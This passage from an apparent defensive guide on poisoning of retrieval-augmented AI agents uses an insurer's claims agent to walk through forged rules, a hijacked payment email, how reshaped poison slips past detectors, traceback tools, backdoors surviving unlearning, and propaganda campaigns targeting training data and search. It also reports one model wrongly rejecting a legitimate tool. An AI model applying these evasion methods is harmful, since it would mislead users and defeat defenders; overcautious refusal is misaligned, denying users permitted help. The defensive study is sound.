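| Judging the content of notes | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links to sources | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Label follows origin | 0% | 0% |

All five versions allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The zeros in the last row come from 192 attempts for each type of attack, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. In a larger set of tests using different kinds of attack, none of Louck's 4,032 attempts succeeded.

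The fourth row tests a simple substitute that Louck wrote for CaMeL and FIDES, not the systems themselves. Louck assumed that the substitute treats everything in memory as clean. An organization that uses FIDES could label its memory notes as untrusted and would then get a different result.

Louck's rule assumes that text is labeled correctly when it arrives. If an attacker controls a trusted channel, false text gets a trusted label. In Louck's tests, one compromised source was not enough to cause a harmful action, but attacks using two independent compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero. Louck recommends at least three confirmations for large payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

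The rule also leaves answers unprotected. An untrusted note can't make the agent send money, but the agent can still repeat its contents to a customer or an employee. Louck suggests showing the source with the answer. That helps if the reader checks the source, but a claims handler who acts on a wrong answer can do as much damage as the agent.

Tracing a value to its source note is also hard, because the agent may combine fragments from several notes or rewrite the value so that it no longer matches the original. Some of Louck's tests found the source by matching text, which an attacker could evade. Attaching the label to each value, as CaMeL does, is more reliable.

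### An email that changes a payment account

Suppose the insurer has approved a $1,200 payment for a burst pipe. It then receives an email from the customer's address with a request to pay into a different account. The customer may have changed banks, or a thief may have taken over the mailbox.

Content screening can't show whether the request is genuine, because a fake one would look the same. Ranking the email lower doesn't help either, because it may be the only document that mentions the new account, and the agent would then find it anyway. The insurer has to keep the account number from reaching the payment tool until it is confirmed.

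| Step | What happens | Label of the account number |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The message arrives in the customer mailbox | Unverified |
| Extraction | A quarantined model copies out the number | Unverified |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that the customer has a new account | Unverified, although the agent wrote the note |
| Customer record | The agent enters the number as a proposed change and later reads it back | Unverified, although a company system returned it |
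| Second email | Another message repeats the request and attaches a bank letter | Unverified, because neither message confirms the other |
| Payment | The agent proposes to pay $1,200 into the new account | Unverified, so the software refuses |

The refusal should lead to a check, since many such requests are genuine. The insurer could ask the bank whether the account belongs to the customer and call the customer on the phone number recorded when the policy began. If the bank and the customer both confirm, the payment can go ahead. Confirmation through the customer's online account would not count if anyone with access to the mailbox could reset the password, because the thief would then control both the mailbox and the account.

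A claims handler could approve the payment instead. The approval screen should show the old and new accounts and indicate that the new number came from an email. If the account or the amount changes afterwards, the approval should no longer be valid.

The insurer can't apply this rule to every fact in a claim. The customer's description of the damage is also Unverified, and requiring two trusted sources for it would force staff to investigate every leak. FIDES allows different rules for different inputs, so the insurer can require a confirmed account and an amount calculated from the approved rules, while accepting the customer's description of the damage. A dishonest customer could still get a small payment for a pipe that never burst, so the insurer must limit how much the agent can pay on a customer's word alone.

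## Finding poisoned data and removing it

Suppose two approvers at the insurer accept a forged rule saying that burst-pipe claims up to $5,000 need no inspection. The forgery now has a valid signature, an entry in the manifest and an Approved label, so it passes every control described so far. The insurer can still catch it by screening its documents for signs of poisoning, or by tracing a wrong answer back to its source.

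### What detectors look for

| Evidence | What the detector looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | Unpredictable wording, odd length or a very close match to the question | Fluent false statements look normal |
| Comparison among retrieved passages | Near-copies, or passages that contradict the rest | Planted texts can outnumber clean ones |
| Model activations | Unusual patterns in the numbers a model computes while answering | Needs access to the model's internals |
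| Attention | Passages with unusually high attention weights, which control how much each word in the prompt affects the next word | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Token influence | Words that push the model towards an answer and recur in several passages | Clean passages that agree can look the same |

A company that uses a hosted model usually can't see its activations, attention or gradients, so it can use only the methods in the first two rows. Neither method helps much against a single plain false statement, like the false notes that got past screening in the agent-memory test.

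Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, make small random changes to a passage or to the retriever's calculations and measure how steadily the passage still matches the question. A text that an attacker has tuned to rank high may depend on a few fragile features, so its match is less steady. With this check, the rate at which poisoned text reached the top 50 results fell to around 30% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The researchers don't expect all poisoned text to be unstable, and a forged rule in ordinary prose may not be.

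### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose 5 of the insurer's 1,000,000 documents are poisoned. A detector catches all five but also flags 1% of clean documents:

999,995 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 2,000 is real. At two minutes each, one person would need more than eight working weeks to check every flagged document. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 200,000.

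A false-positive rate of even 1% may be optimistic. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested a detector called DRS with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean passages. It flagged an average of 10.3% of them across four collections.

The insurer could instead screen only the passages retrieved for each question. No one would then have to review 10,000 documents, but each false alarm would remove a clean passage from the prompt. With five passages per question and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 5% of questions would lose at least one clean passage.

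The same detector is far more useful after a complaint, when staff can run it on just the passages closest to the disputed question. If they check 20 passages and five are poisoned, they can expect an average of 0.15 false alarms.

### Why a good benchmark score can fail

Many detectors give each passage a score and raise an alarm if the score is above a fixed threshold. A common measure of their quality, AUROC, is the probability that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random clean one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay high even when the alarm no longer works.

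Kumar and Sahaym tested ten defences in October 2026 on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. They changed the form of the poison but kept its false claims. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every planted text. When they deleted the question, the search still retrieved 93% of the planted texts. In a medical collection, the planted texts were unusually short, so they added shuffled words to bring the texts up to normal length.

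| Detector and poison | AUROC | Poison missed at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, texts with the question | 0.953 | 19.1% |
| RAGuard, same texts without the question | 0.758 | 76.3% |
| The researchers' own detector, short medical texts | 1.000 | 0% |
| Same detector, padded medical texts | 0.953 | 98.6% |

The researchers' detector had learned to treat short texts as suspicious, so padding pushed nearly all the planted texts below the threshold, although most still scored higher than clean ones. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 5% of clean passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%, but an organization can't tell that its threshold needs lowering unless it has examples of the new poison.

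When Kumar and Sahaym removed both clues from the medical poison, AUROC fell to 0.503, and no threshold could separate the poisoned texts from clean ones. Removing the clues also weakened the attack, because the search retrieved only 18% of these texts.

Published tests of defences often use poison with clues that make it easy to detect. Of 21 evaluations, Kumar and Sahaym found eight that used poison containing the question and five that used poison with another clue, such as length or repetition. In one test of an attention-based detector, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones had 100, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

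Kumar and Sahaym had to reimplement most of the defences and used only 40 evaluation questions per collection, so the exact rates may not hold for other systems or data. A buyer should still ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The poisoned documents used in the test should be similar in length to the buyer's own documents and should not repeat the question.

### Combining answers from separate passages

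Some defences don't try to identify the poisoned passage. They limit how much any one passage can change the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a system called RobustRAG, one version of which works as follows:

1. Software divides the retrieved passages into separate groups.
2. The model answers the question once from each group.
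3. Software counts how many of these answers contain each keyword.
4. The model writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages.

RobustRAG answers a question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so one poisoned passage can corrupt only one of them. Xiang and colleagues can therefore calculate, for some questions, that the final answer will be correct whatever the attacker writes. Their tests mainly allowed one poisoned passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had this guarantee for 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no guarantee. The calculation requires the correct answer, so it can be done on a test set but can't certify the answer to a new question.

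*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each passage. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model answers from that set. If two sets tie for largest, the software keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

Let k be the number of retrieved passages and k′ the number that are poisoned. Shen and colleagues prove two results:

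- If k′ ≤ k/5 and the contradiction checker's error rates are low enough, the chance that the chosen set contains no poison approaches 1 as k grows.
- If k′ < k/2 and the checker never makes a mistake, the chosen set consists of exactly the clean passages.

Both results assume that the clean passages are relevant and agree with each other. The first result gives no precise figure for a system that retrieves only five passages. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved passages, a planted instruction in the top-ranked passage cut an ordinary system's accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.6% to 31.2%, and ReliabilityRAG's from 66.0% to 59.6%.

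These defences depend on poisoned passages being a minority. If they outnumber the useful clean ones, Xiang and colleagues note, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. PoisonedRAG often creates that situation. Its released texts for Natural Questions filled all of the top five retrieval results for 86 of 100 questions. Kumar and Sahaym's version of the ReliabilityRAG contradiction check missed 93.5% of this attack's poisoned passages and discarded 45.8% of the clean ones.

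A majority can also be wrong without an attack. If four old documents at the insurer give the inspection threshold as $1,000 and one new rule gives it as $1,500, the majority answer is still $1,000. Withdrawing the old documents solves this. Shen and colleagues also offer a version that samples passages by reliability weight, and the insurer could set those weights from its integrity labels.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

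*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that traces poisoned passages from a question and its wrong answer. It retrieves the top k passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to produce the wrong answer. It sets aside the passages that are and searches again until it has found k clean ones.

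Across three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Staff can ask the original question again without the flagged passages. If the answer is still wrong, the error probably came from the model rather than from poisoned passages.

Commands in a poisoned passage can make RAGForensics misjudge it, because the model that judges each passage also reads the commands. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. The attacks still succeeded 55–97% of the time after RAGForensics had removed what it found.

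Their own system, RAGOrigin, avoids asking a model for a verdict on each passage. It goes down the search results in groups of k and checks whether each group produces the wrong answer, stopping when half the groups tested do not. This can catch planted texts that ranked just below the top k and would move up after a clean-up. Each text u then gets a score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the text's similarity to the question. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. The system puts all three on a common scale, averages them, and splits the texts into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, which it treats as poisoned.

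In the main tests, RAGOrigin missed almost no poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean texts it examined. Removing the texts it found cut the success rate of all nine attacks to 1% or less. A trace took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

These results may somewhat overstate how well RAGOrigin works. Kumar and Sahaym checked 500 planted texts from its released data and found the target question in all of them, and two parts of the score reward a close match to the question. The method also always divides the texts into two groups, so it will flag some as poisoned even when the model hallucinated the answer. Someone needs to read the flagged texts before deleting anything.

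A June 2026 method, TRACE, looks for poison before the model answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure the influence of each token xᵢ like this:

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

Here y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and the formula measures how much a small change to the token's vector would affect the probability of that phrase. TRACE collects the most influential words in each passage and keeps those that recur in several. It then repeats the test with each recurring word or phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

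At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught 95–100% of poisoned questions on three models, compared with 85–99% for RAGForensics, and took less time. A more balanced setting caught about 88% and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions, or about 130 a day for an agent that answers 1,000 clean questions daily. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, because clean passages that agree look much like coordinated poison.

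TRACE often reveals the answer the attacker wanted, which investigators can then search for. But it needs the model's gradients, while RAGForensics and RAGOrigin also work with hosted models.

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin rely on someone reporting the wrong answer. A customer who receives $4,200 because of a forged rule has no reason to complain, so the insurer also has to check a random sample of paid claims.

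### The removal procedure

Suppose the forged inspection rule entered the corpus on 3 March, and on 20 March an auditor finds a $4,200 payment made without an inspection. The insurer should take these steps in order:

1. **Freeze.** Suspend the agent's burst-pipe payments, stop admitting documents, and save copies of the index, memory and logs. Deleting the rule first could destroy the evidence.
2. **Trace.** Find the text behind the payment, who submitted it, and what else came from the same account.
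3. **Revoke.** Mark the forged version as withdrawn, restore the previous one, and block any stolen account or signing key.
4. **Find all derived data.** List every passage, embedding, summary, memory note, cached answer, graph entry and training set made from the forgery.
5. **Rebuild.** Delete those items and make new ones from approved documents.
6. **Retest.** Ask the original question, several rewordings and some routine questions. Check the retrieved passages too, because a model can answer correctly by luck with the poison still in its prompt.
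7. **Review past decisions.** Find the payments and answers that relied on the forgery, and correct them.

The time this takes depends largely on records made before the incident.

| Step | Record that makes it quick | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Inventory of the agents and decisions that use each source | The insurer has to stop every agent |
| Trace | The exact passages in each prompt | Staff search a corpus that may have changed since |
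| Revoke | Links between versions, and the name of each approver | Staff may restore another bad version |
| Find derived data | Links from each item to its sources | A text search finds copies but misses paraphrases |
| Rebuild | Manifest, and the versions of the software and models | The new index may bring back the poison or behave differently |
| Retest | The original question and settings | Staff can't reproduce the failure |
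| Review decisions | Links from each decision to the passages used | Staff have to review every decision in the period |

Finding poisoned text sometimes requires more detailed records than those of whole documents. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a wrong answer to particular words within a passage by masking suspect words and running the prompt again. This method needs a log with document identifiers, chunk boundaries and the exact text the model received. It helps when an attacker has added one sentence to a genuine rule, since deleting the whole passage would also remove the rule.

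### Why deleting the source is not enough

In *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Chinese for "Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), the blogger Eric (August 2026) tested what happens between steps 3 and 5. An unapproved edit changed a refund deadline from 30 days to 180. Eric then revoked the edit in the list of sources without rebuilding the searchable corpus, and all five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version. After a rebuild, none did. This result followed from the design, because the system searched only the corpus. The test shows how the failure works but doesn't measure how often it occurs at companies.

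Deleted data can also survive wherever software stores its own copy. A cache can repeat an answer after the rule behind it has been removed, and a summary can contain the false claim in different words. If these items link to their sources, staff can remove them one by one. The merged descriptions in LightRAG, the system from the building-regulations test, have no such links, so the safe remedy is to rebuild the whole graph.

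Vector databases also complicate removal. Many use an index called HNSW, which links each vector to its close neighbours to speed up searches. Removing a vector would break those links, so software often performs a soft delete, which marks the vector as deleted but leaves it in the file. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), searches computed 672.7 distances on average both before and after a soft delete, which suggests they still passed through the deleted vectors. True deletion reduced the average slightly, to 669.9.

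Soft deletion should keep a poisoned passage out of the results as long as every search skips passages marked as deleted. It is less safe for secrets, because Liu and colleagues report that someone who obtains the index file can partly reconstruct the text of soft-deleted vectors until the operator rebuilds the index. One defence encrypts each user's vectors and discards the key on deletion, and in one test an attacker then recovered none of the wording. The operator has to store the keys separately from the index and apply deletions to backups too, because restoring an old backup could bring back both the secret and the poisoned passage.

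### When poison has reached a trained model

If the insurer fine-tuned a model on claims decided under the forged rule, rebuilding the index won't correct the weights. It has three options:

- **Retraining** starts again from the original model with the bad examples removed. With about 20,000 past claims this is practical, provided the insurer kept the training set and a record of where each example came from.
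- **Rollback** restores an earlier version of the model. It is the fastest option, but the insurer must have saved that version and must know that its training data came before the poison.
- **Unlearning** trains the existing model further to make it forget something. It is the least certain option, because a behaviour that no longer shows up in tests may still appear with a trigger, as some backdoors did after clean training.

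The insurer should retrain or roll back if it can. Until then, it should stop using the model for the affected decisions.

### Reviewing past decisions

Suppose the agent handled 3,000 claims between 3 and 20 March. If the logs link each decision to its passages, a search might show that the forged rule was in the prompt for 140 of them, and that 22 of those led to payments without a required inspection. Staff can start with those 22, whereas without the links they would have to go through all 3,000.

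Staff can also rerun the other 118 with the forged rule removed. A changed decision is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the rule affected the original decision, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Staff should also check what the agent told customers. A customer who was told no inspection was needed may already have repaired the pipe and thrown away the evidence, and the insurer will have to decide that claim without it.

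## Dealing with the open web and bought models

The removal procedure depends on the insurer's records of its own documents. The insurer has no such records for the text used to train its bought model, or for the web pages its agent finds. It can still question the model's supplier, test the model before relying on it, and limit how far the agent relies on web pages.

### What to ask a model's supplier

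In the joint guidance, NSA expects a model's developer to give assurances about the model's data and sources, and to certify that none of the training data was known to be compromised. NSA advises buyers to be cautious about any model without such assurances and to consider requiring a formal certificate. Buyers should also find out which earlier models a model was built from, because a compromised model can affect those built from it.

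The word "known" weakens the certificate, because a developer that never looked for poison could sign it truthfully. NSA also acknowledges that it can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering training data at web scale and calls the task "a best-effort endeavor". It says developers would ideally describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. The insurer should ask what share of planted documents a filter missed, and whether the test included fluent false statements as well as gibberish.

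Some developers give details that a buyer can check. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports that the model's developers removed web domains sanctioned under EU law and filtered the remaining Russian-language text by topic. A buyer can compare a list of excluded domains with known propaganda sites, but a general promise to use high-quality data is hard to check.

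### What public disclosures reveal

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the types of other data used. For text they collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content.

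Voluntary disclosure has declined. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, scored large AI developers on 100 points of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

A buyer could use the EU summary to check whether a developer had collected text from a large propaganda site, but not to detect poisoning, because the summary names domains without showing the text taken from them. A few hundred poisoned pages could be on small sites below the 10% cut-off, or in the comments of a respectable site on the list. Even if a domain is not listed, the developer may have collected its articles from other sites that copied them.

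### Testing a model without its training data

The insurer can run the same few hundred past claims through every new version of the model before using it, and keep the old version available. The NSA treats gradual changes in performance as a sign of ordinary drift, in which incoming data slowly diverges from the training data. An abrupt change is more likely to indicate an attack. With a bought model, a sudden change may result from an update instead, so the insurer has to compare versions before drawing a conclusion. These tests would still miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among the test claims.

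The NSA also suggests combining several different models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. The insurer could have a second company's model check large payments. But both companies may have trained on the same public web archive, so agreement between their models is weaker evidence than it seems. The insurer still needs the limits on what the agent may do.

### Campaigns aimed at training data

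Some groups openly try to poison models. In January 2026, one launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links they can hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect faulty data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the data as computer code with logic errors and other bugs. A member told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

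Landymore describes the group's aims and method but reports no effect on any model. General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned, so the project would probably need many more pages than an attacker planting a simple backdoor. AI companies may also learn to recognize and remove the material.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM*. Several research groups believe its main purpose is to influence AI models, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

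*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl's web archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 pages of the network's English-language content a year later. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly crawl of about two billion, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions can influence a model even when they make up a small share of its training data, whether or not the opinions were written as a chat with an assistant. But further training weakened the effect, and developers filter Common Crawl before using it.

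DFRLab gave one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest, to test whether the article was in its training data.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Article from the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
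| Site from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty pages, because the text loads through scripts | Not reproduced |
| Pravda articles | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most are newer than the model |

The RT result is good evidence that state propaganda entered the weights of one model. It does not show that the model would present the article's claims as true if asked about them. The Doppelgänger result shows that thousands of archived pages may leave no trace that this test can find. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but for Pravda it showed only that the pages were available to developers.

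Testing newer models without web access separates what they learned in training from what they find by searching. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes such a test by the Institute of the Estonian Language, which asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives. Anthropic's models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The scores help a buyer compare models, but they can't show whether a poor result came from planted text, ordinary bias in the data or weaker safety training.

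### Campaigns that reached search results

False text can affect a search much sooner because no one has to train a model on it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI systems to collect. One story claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The post gave the vice president's age as 205, but DuckDuckGo's AI search summary still repeated the claim as fact for a time.

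The summary appears to have been corrected since. That is consistent with the story having affected search, and AdNews gives no evidence that it changed any model's weights. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the group's posts were clearly satire. The posts may not harm people who recognize the joke, but an agent may still repeat it.

More serious falsehoods have spread the same way. In October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported within two weeks that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's false claims.

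The evidence on the Pravda network is more mixed. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

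In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots several times and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, rather than successful grooming. Their sample was small and entirely in English, and they ran the test on one day in April 2025.

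A test aimed at data voids produced much higher rates. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth and a third of all their answers. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

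The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. It suggests that language and the choice of sources matter. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions.

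The citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation. They also did not increase before the election, and the researchers mainly attribute them to how the assistants select sources, not to a coordinated campaign. Most of the answers were factually correct, so a citation to a state outlet did not necessarily mean the assistant had repeated a falsehood.

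Pravda has therefore reached some chatbot answers through search, mostly when people ask narrow questions. An effect on trained weights is still only a possibility, and *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) also describes it that way. The insurer's agent faces a similar data void when it is asked about a rare pipe fitting or a small local contractor, because one dishonest person could write most of the pages it finds.

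### Choosing which sites the agent may use

An allow-list limits the agent to approved websites, so it loses any useful information on other sites. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured a similar loss at an Icelandic service that answers questions about the EU. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-vetted articles and once from the open web.

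| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews finding that the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, among answers that addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one source flagged | 6%, all as outdated | 35%, as untrustworthy or irrelevant |

The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, which explains much of the missing coverage. When the articles lacked the answer, the system usually said so. This is safer than giving a confident answer from a bad source, but users may then turn to an ordinary chatbot. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Web answers with flagged sources were written about as well as the others, so the insurer's staff can't judge the sources by the quality of the writing.

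The search software has to enforce an allow-list of trusted domains. When Einarsson and colleagues instead put such a list in the model's prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. Some of the other citations may have been good, but the list clearly did not restrict the model to those domains.

Even a strictly enforced list can let bad text through. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that a page on an honest site may mix the owner's text with text from users. A shop's product description and a stranger's review, for example, share a domain. The paper proposes hiding the untrusted parts of a page from the agent. False claims can also enter through citations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources.

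A blocklist, which excludes known bad sites, preserves more coverage but always lags behind the attacker. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard's explanation that Pravda keeps adding domains and that its claims also appear elsewhere. GDI tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. Using the list reduced the number of answers whose search results included the listed sites from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show an effect.

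NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports a much better result. NewsGuard says that combining its site ratings with its database of false claims "completely eliminated" the false claims it tested. Unlike a blocklist, a database of claims can catch a false claim copied to a new domain, but only if someone has already recorded the claim. NewsGuard was also testing its own product, so a buyer should repeat the test with claims that are not yet in the database.

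### How copied pages defeat source counting

The NSA calls decisions about which domains to trust for web-crawled training data "ad-hoc and insufficient". It recommends relying on agreement among many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison a large number of them. The same idea could apply to live search, but it works only if the websites are independent.

Suppose each source has a probability p of giving a particular wrong price for a plumbing job. If m sources make their mistakes independently, the probability that all of them give that price is:

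P(all wrong) = pᵐ

If an agent checks a price on three independent sites, and each has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.001. If two of the sites copied the price from the third, that probability is 0.1, and finding more copies doesn't lower it. An attacker who runs all three sites can raise it to 1.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the Pravda network had 150 sites and republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. A system that measures corroboration by counting domains could mistake one state-media story for 150 independent confirmations.

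Models make this mistake when copies look different enough. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They put false pages at the top of real search results and counted how often the models recommended the attacker's product or service.

| False pages in the search results | Average success |
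|---|---|
| One page that appears to come from an authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently unrelated pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An authoritative-looking page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Attacks succeeded more often as the number of different-looking sources rose, but not when the same source was repeated. Prompting the model to check sources against each other helped but did not stop the attacks. The choice of model made more difference, with overall attack success ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures apply when the attacker's pages have already reached the top of the results, which may be hard for popular searches. Claude's caution also led it to reject a legitimate software tool in 8 of 10 cases in a separate test without any attack.

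The remedy is to count the original sources of a claim instead of the pages that repeat it. In one of GDI's tests, Claude found reports from two Russian outlets, Sputnik and TASS, that Russia had captured a village in Ukraine. Claude noted that both relied on the Russian Defence Ministry and that it had found no independent confirmation. The insurer's agent should likewise treat ten price guides as one source if they all take their figures from the same supplier. If it can't tell where a page's figure came from, it should not count the page as confirmation.

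Requiring independent sources to agree also makes the agent slower to use new information. A manufacturer's recall notice may be the only source on the day it appears, and some topics never get a second independent source.

### Snapshots and a permanent low label

A snapshot is a saved copy of a page, like the insurer's March copy of the plumbing prices. It lets investigators see exactly what the agent read, but it covers only the pages that someone chose to save. The NSA advises using only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

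The remaining option is to let the agent read the whole web but permanently label every live page Unverified, even if the page passes a filter, agrees with other pages or hasn't changed for a year. An approved snapshot of a page can receive a higher label.

| Method | Effect on freshness | Effect on coverage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced allow-list | None on approved sites | Loses all other sites | Approved sites carry users' posts and copied claims |
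| Agreement among independent sources | Delays new facts until another source confirms them | Loses facts with only one source | Copies look independent |
| Verified snapshots | Information ages from the day of the copy | Limited to saved pages | The reviewer misses a false statement |
| Permanent low label | None | None | The agent repeats a false statement in an answer |

The low label should be the insurer's default because it loses no information and does not depend on recognizing bad sites. If the software enforces the label, a false page can't authorize a payment, but the agent's answers can still be false. The insurer can add the other methods where a wrong answer would cause serious harm.

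Staff could approve a saved table of repair prices every three months and have the agent use it to calculate payments. The agent could still search the live web for newer prices. If a plumber's invoice is for $1,200 and the table gives $800, a web page showing that prices have risen would be a reason to send the claim to a person, but not to pay the extra $400 automatically.

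## What the controls cost and how far to take them

Most of the cost of classifying an agent's data is people's time, because the computing is cheap. For example, sending a plumber's invoice to a person takes a few minutes of somebody's time.

### Where the money goes

Permission checks add very little latency. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the check added 19 milliseconds, of which about 14 went on contacting the authorization server and less than one on applying the rule. Requests were slightly faster on average with the check (3.9 seconds) than without it (4.2 seconds), because the commercial model's response time varied by far more than 19 milliseconds.

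Running the agent's tool calls on the organization's server, so that users can't skip the check, slowed the system more. The median response time rose from 3.4 to 6.4 seconds. With 25 requests running at once, throughput fell from 4.2 to 2.6 requests a second. These tests measured the time to a complete answer, so a system that displays each answer as the model writes it would feel faster.

A shared system with permission checks also saves money. If five departments each ran their own copies of two models, the organization would pay for ten copies instead of two.

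Storage costs almost nothing. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes of five million passages fill 160 megabytes. Saving a 20-kilobyte prompt for each of 60,000 claims takes 1.2 gigabytes a year. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes for the insurer's 20,000 rules. The main expense of signing is paying someone to read each rule first.

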